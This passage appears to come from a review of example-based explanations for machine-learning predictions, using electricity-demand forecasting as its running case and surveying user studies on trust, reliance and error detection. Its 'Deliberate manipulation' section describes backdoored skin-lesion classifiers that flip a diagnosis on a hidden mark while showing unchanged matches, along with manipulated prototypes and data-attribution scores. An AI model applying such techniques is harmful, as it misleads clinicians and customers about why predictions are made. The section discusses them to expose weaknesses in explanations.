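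Soria and colleagues then calculated how many of the best matches a display must show to guarantee the prediction, whatever the remaining scores are. Displays often show ten. The average needed was about 9 for handwritten digits, 25 for cars and 239 for birds. For cars, it was 12 for correct predictions and 141 for wrong ones, so a high number may help flag doubtful predictions. The guarantee is very strict because it covers combinations of scores that real images may never produce.

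With forecasts, the omitted cases can be similar windows for which the model forecast something else. Suppose ten past days are about equally similar to tomorrow in the raw data. The network forecasts 20,000 megawatts for three of them and 17,500 for the other seven. If the engineer sees only the first three, the forecast of 20,000 for tomorrow looks well supported. Seeing the other seven would let her infer that the network is using something the distance measure leaves out, perhaps a holiday flag.

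She can avoid this by deciding in advance to see every case within a fixed distance, along with the spread of the network's forecasts for those cases. If she matches on the last layer, those forecasts will mostly agree, so she should look at the spread of recorded outcomes instead. A search restricted to cases with the same prediction, as in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, excludes any disagreement between predictions.

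### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who controls the model can also make it produce misleading cases. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with parts of car photographs and adjusted the network to use them. The best version still identified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. One of its explanations matched a bird's eye to a car's headlight. Readers would probably reject that match, but the network would work just as well with prototypes that happened to look convincing.

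In a second experiment, Baniecki and Biecek trained skin-lesion classifiers to change their diagnosis when an image contained a small hidden mark. The attack worked on 82% to 91% of the marked images. The matches the classifiers displayed stayed close to those for the unmarked image, so a viewer could not tell from them why the diagnosis had changed.

Rankings of influential training data are vulnerable to manipulation too. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that an attacker can systematically alter them for simple classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied schemes that pay people according to how much their data influenced a model. One kind of manipulated data increased the payments by 185% to 643%. It exploited the fact that many methods tend to give unusual cases high scores, which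 is similar to the weakness that Hanawa and colleagues found in influence functions. In May 2026, *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* noted that research on these methods still rarely considers participants who manipulate the scores while keeping the model useful.

These attacks all targeted models of images, text or tables, but a company selling electricity forecasts could mislead its customers without using one. It could try several distance measures and stretches of history, then show whichever neighbours best supported its forecast. A customer can prevent that by having the company fix the measure, the corpus and the number of neighbours before it makes the forecast. To detect a network trained to produce misleading neighbours, the customer would have to run it on altered inputs.

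## What people conclude from the cases they are shown

Even if three cold Wednesdays accurately reflect how the New England network works, the engineer may draw the wrong conclusion from them. She might like the explanation, or trust the network more because of it, without getting better at predicting what the network will do or at deciding how many power stations to start. Researchers have measured liking, trust, prediction and decisions, but rarely in the same study, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

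### Predicting what a time-series model will do

Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues, in *XAI for Time Series Classification*, asked 65 students and researchers in informatics to predict the output of three models that classify daily curves. One model separated winter days from summer days using Italian households' electricity demand. The other two separated weekends from weekdays, one using the number of pedestrians in Melbourne's Chinatown and the other using demand at a car-charging station.

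All the participants first studied three real, typical days from each class. One group saw only these. Another also saw a counterfactual for each day, an altered version that the model put in the other class. The last group could also edit the curves and watch the classification change. Each participant then guessed how the model would classify ten new days from each of up to three datasets. These are the percentages they got right:

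| Shown beforehand | Italian demand | Chinatown | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical days | 65.9 | 79.4 | 65.3 | 70.2 |
| Typical days and counterfactuals | 61.9 | 81.3 | 54.4 | 65.9 |
| Both, with editing | 60.2 | 76.2 | 55.7 | 64.0 |

The extra information did not help, but each group had only 16 to 24 people, so the differences may be due to chance. Håvardstun and colleagues suggest that people who could test a rule of thumb dropped it after finding exceptions, although it worked most of the time. Those people also spent no longer on the task than the others, about 16 minutes.

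No group went without examples, so the study can't show how much the typical days helped. Guessing at random would be right half the time, but always choosing the more common class could do better. In one dataset, 259 of the 363 days belonged to the same class, so this strategy would match an accurate classifier about 71% of the time. The published table lists these numbers under Italian demand, but they probably belong to Chinatown, because the other 104 days are almost exactly two in seven, the share of weekend days in a week. If so, the participants' 79% on Chinatown was only about 8 points better than always answering "weekday".

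People were worst at predicting the classifier on car charging, where it was right only 57% of the time. Knowing how weekends differ from weekdays helps little in predicting a model that often confuses the two.

A study of 14 control-room operators in copper mining and paper-pulp production had a related problem. In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the operators a dashboard that showed how much weight a forecasting model put on each sensor, then covered the forecast and asked the operators to predict it. Only 4 of the 13 operators whose strategies the paper reports used the explanations. The other nine checked their usual sensors and predicted the process itself rather than the model's forecast.

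An operator who is good at forecasting electricity demand will also predict an accurate model's forecasts well, even without understanding the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend that the hidden forecasts people are asked to predict include both right and wrong ones. A test of past cases would need the same precaution, because an engineer can learn about electricity demand from a past day as well as about the model.

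The largest of these forecasting studies tested feature attributions. In *TSFeatLIME*, Ma, McAreavey and Liu (2024) showed 160 people forecasts of monthly furniture sales or electricity demand and asked them questions about the forecasts. One question was whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay the same if sales the previous December had been higher. Half of the participants also saw a chart of how much each past month contributed. Among people without a computer-science background, the chart improved scores (p = 0.021). A randomly chosen person with the chart would outscore one without it about 65% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Among computer scientists, the chart made no difference (50%).

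The questions suited attributions, since a positive bar on the chart gives the answer almost directly. People with the chart also got written feedback after answering. Nobody seems to have run the same test with past cases. They would probably do worse, because a list of similar months doesn't isolate the effect of one December.

In a stock-price study by Eini Porat and colleagues, people recognised a model's predictions after seeing six segments. This is still the best evidence that examples teach people about a forecaster, but the model based each prediction on the previous price plus some noise, so there was little to learn.

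### Liking the cases and trusting the model

Clinicians seem to like explanations by past cases. Crabbé and colleagues showed ten of them a SimplEx explanation for a patient called Joe, who a network predicted would die of prostate cancer. The explanation gave a weight of 66% to Bill, who had died of the disease, and 34% to Max, who had survived. Nine of the ten agreed that it was important to know which features made two patients more or less similar. Six thought the weights mattered and three did not. Six agreed that they would have doubted the prediction if Bill had survived, and three disagreed.

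These are opinions about a single explanation. Nobody checked whether the clinicians could tell a good prediction from a bad one, or whether they would have treated Joe differently.

People can also trust a model highly whichever cases they see. Eini Porat and colleagues interviewed three intensive-care clinicians about a model that predicts heart rate, using segments chosen by their own method, INSIGHTS, by ProtoDash or at random. The clinicians called the model good and trustworthy every time, although they rarely learned anything about its behaviour from the random segments. With the INSIGHTS segments, they commented on how it handled oscillations, and one noticed that it favoured the latest three steps, which matched a setting in the model. Their trust may have been justified, since even the random segments showed the predictions next to the true values, but it did not indicate how much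 they had understood.

A larger study, *Cases are King* by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, used tables of personal data. Its 89 participants used a system that predicts whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal alcohol limit, based on the most similar earlier drinker. Some participants filled in a form, while others answered a series of questions that narrowed down the search. The researchers expected the questions to make the explanations more convincing, but the questions had no detectable effect on how good or convincing people found the explanations, or on their trust.

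Gates and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that people will accept cases found by an opaque search. It is also worrying for anyone who cares whether the cases are faithful, because readers who don't mind how a system found a case may not ask whether the search used the forecasting model at all. A case from the raw history could convince them just as well as one from the network's representation.

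About half of the system's predictions were wrong, and participants were not told which. Average ratings were still above the neutral midpoint for every type of explanation.

Some studies measure only whether people find an explanation convincing. *ProtoSSL*, a 2026 paper on heart traces, asks participants, among other things, whether the match between a typical trace and the new one is convincing. A yes is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but people could find the match equally convincing when the diagnosis is wrong.

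### Noticing when the model is wrong

To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers need to include wrong predictions and see who follows them. *Over-reliance* means following the model when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists measures of both alongside simpler ones, such as how often people agree with the model. Agreement alone can mislead, because someone who always agrees with a model that is right eight times in ten will be 80% accurate but will also follow every wrong prediction.

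Explanations can raise people's agreement with a model without improving their accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read neutral written explanations, which did not use past cases, followed a model's predictions more often than people who saw only the predictions, but they were no more accurate.

With images, the choice of cases affects how well people notice mistakes. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, and asked whether a network had classified them correctly. Half of the 36 classifications were wrong. One group saw the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class, chosen by a twin system, and the other saw three images typical of that class.

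| | Nearest | Typical |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong classifications (5 = most correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of right classifications | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of judgements that were right | 65% | 70% |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per image | 15.7 | 12.9 |

When the network misreads a digit, the nearest images in the predicted class are often unusual ones that look like the misread digit, so the mistake seems reasonable. Typical images of that class make the mismatch easier to see. People who saw typical images made better judgements but did not trust the system more or find the explanations more helpful, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the benefit.

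The published formula for choosing typical images compares each candidate with the median image of its class, not with the digit being explained. Unless an earlier search narrows the candidates, every digit that the network classifies as a 4 will come with the same three examples. A fixed chart of typical digits might therefore work equally well.

The New England engineer could do the same by looking at both the days most like tomorrow and typical days with demand near 20,000 megawatts. If the typical days were all much colder than tomorrow, she would have a reason to question the forecast. No one seems to have tested this with forecasts.

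The strongest evidence that cases can improve decisions comes from a small study on tables and text. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people either to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 or to identify the profession described in an online biography. Each person made 16 decisions alone, then repeated them with a model's predictions. Eight of the predictions came with feature attributions, and the other eight came with the two nearest training examples, along with the model's prediction and the true answer for each example.

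When shown attributions, people did no better than they had alone, and they relied too much on wrong predictions. When shown examples, they relied less on wrong predictions and did better than either they or the model did alone. They could not have done this just by copying the nearest example's true answer, which would have been right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for professions.

There are several reasons not to expect the same benefit in a control room:

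- Nobody saw the predictions without an explanation, so the examples may have reduced over-reliance only in comparison with attributions.
- The model was wrong on 6 of the 16 decisions, or 37.5%, compared with about 19% and 25% on ordinary test data. Doubting it therefore cost participants less than it normally would.
- Most participants had a lot of experience with machine learning, and they had to think aloud, which may have made them more careful.

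Earlier results also conflict. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which examples were worse than attributions at helping people decide when to rely on a model, and others in which examples helped people detect errors. According to Gates and colleagues, a set of studies by Kenny, Ford, Quinn and Keane with 184 participants found that cases mainly affected how people understood a classifier's mistakes.

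### Why cases can help, and how they can mislead

People can check a past case against their own knowledge. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one participant accepted an income example as similar because the two people worked similar hours and had similar education. The examples also let people form their own view first, which highlighted words in a biography did not. One participant complained that the highlighting made them "think less". These comments help explain the better decisions, but the study did not test this explanation separately.

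People may also give the wrong reason for a resemblance, such as the cold when the real reason is the stuck thermometer. Chen and colleagues recorded something similar with feature attributions. When the model predicted "professor" for a biography full of medical terms, a participant decided that the person could be a medical professor and accepted the prediction. No study here measured how often people make up such reasons for past cases. A study could show some people real neighbours and others random days from the same season, then ask both groups why the model considered the days similar. If both groups answered with equal confidence, people would be making up reasons rather than learning the model's reasons from the cases.

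One vivid case might also influence people more than a long record. Suppose demand exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts on 2 of the last 40 cold Wednesdays, and one of them ended in a blackout. If the blackout day is among the three on her screen, the engineer may prepare for a shortage as though it were likely, although the chance is about 5% judging by the record. If that day isn't shown, she may not consider a shortage at all.

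None of these studies measured this effect. The nearest evidence comes from comments that Chen and colleagues collected. One person settled on a high income as soon as they saw a 55-hour working week, and a similar example from the practice round occasionally swayed people's later decisions.

Researchers are also trying out language models as substitutes for human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) prompts a model to respond as a study participant who sees a prediction and its two nearest neighbours. This would make it easy to compare many displays, but a vivid case may not affect a language model as it would a person, so researchers would need to check the results with people.

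### What to show beside each case

A similar case whose outcome differs from the prediction gives the reader a reason to doubt it. Gates and colleagues tested this by adding the most similar drinker whose outcome was the opposite of the prediction. People found these explanations less convincing and trusted the system less, by roughly 0.3 points on a five-point scale, than when they saw only the most similar drinker.

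Gates and colleagues call this effect detrimental. But when half the predictions are wrong, less trust may be what a good display should produce. The researchers did not ask people to decide whether each prediction was right, so the results can't settle the question. In an earlier study that Gates and colleagues describe, Doyle and others found that opposite cases were useful when people already thought a recommendation was wrong, but of little use overall.

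An explanation can also show the model's past errors. Chen and colleagues put the model's prediction and the true answer next to each example, and they argue that a mismatch helped people see when a prediction was unreliable. They did not test a version without the true answers, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

A general summary of past accuracy may not work as well. The operators' dashboard showed how precise earlier forecasts had been, but Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, report that some operators mistook the ranges on this display for the limits they should keep the process within. Even after an explanation, the operators generally did not use the display to judge the forecast. An engineer might find it easier to understand that the network's forecast was 2,500 megawatts too low on a particular January day, though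 nobody has compared the two displays.

She also needs to know how similar the nearest case is. Participants in the pub study seemed to notice how similar the two drinkers were, since it affected how convincing they found the explanation and how much they trusted the system. Adding a table of similarities and differences did not score significantly higher than showing the case alone, perhaps because participants could easily compare five facts about two drinkers. Two weeks of hourly demand are much harder to compare by eye. A similarity score alone would not help much, especially if it is rescaled so that the best match always gets 1. It would be more useful to tell her that tomorrow is farther from its nearest neighbour than 95% of past winter days were from theirs.

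### The people in the cases

New England's total demand does not show anything about a single household, but a company that forecasts demand for individual homes could end up showing one customer another customer's demand for a day, including when the house was empty. Håvardstun and colleagues also used real records as the typical days in their study, although they could have used averages.

Removing names only partly protects patients' privacy. The prostate-cancer records that Crabbé and colleagues used were de-identified, but an explanation still shows a patient's age, disease stage and treatment, and whether he died. If a doctor builds the corpus from patients she knows, others who know them may recognise them.

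When the corpus is the training data, each case also reveals that a particular person's record was used to train the model. If the model was trained only on cancer patients, this reveals the person's diagnosis. Someone who already has a person's record could check whether it was in the training data by submitting it and seeing whether the nearest case is at a distance of zero. An outsider could also gradually copy much of the corpus by submitting many slightly different inputs and collecting a new neighbour each time.

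If the method ranks cases by influence, people with unusual records may be the most exposed, because the few cases with very large gradients would appear in many explanations.

A company can reduce these risks, but each measure makes the explanations less useful in some way:

- It can draw the cases from a separate corpus of people who have agreed to appear in it. This protects the people in the training data, but the agreed corpus may contain no close match for an unusual customer.
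- It can show the average of several similar people. This hides individuals better, but it also smooths away the sharp peaks that a forecaster may need to see.
- It can limit the number of queries and round the distances. This makes copying the corpus slower, but it also gets in the way of an honest user who wants to test the model on many altered inputs.
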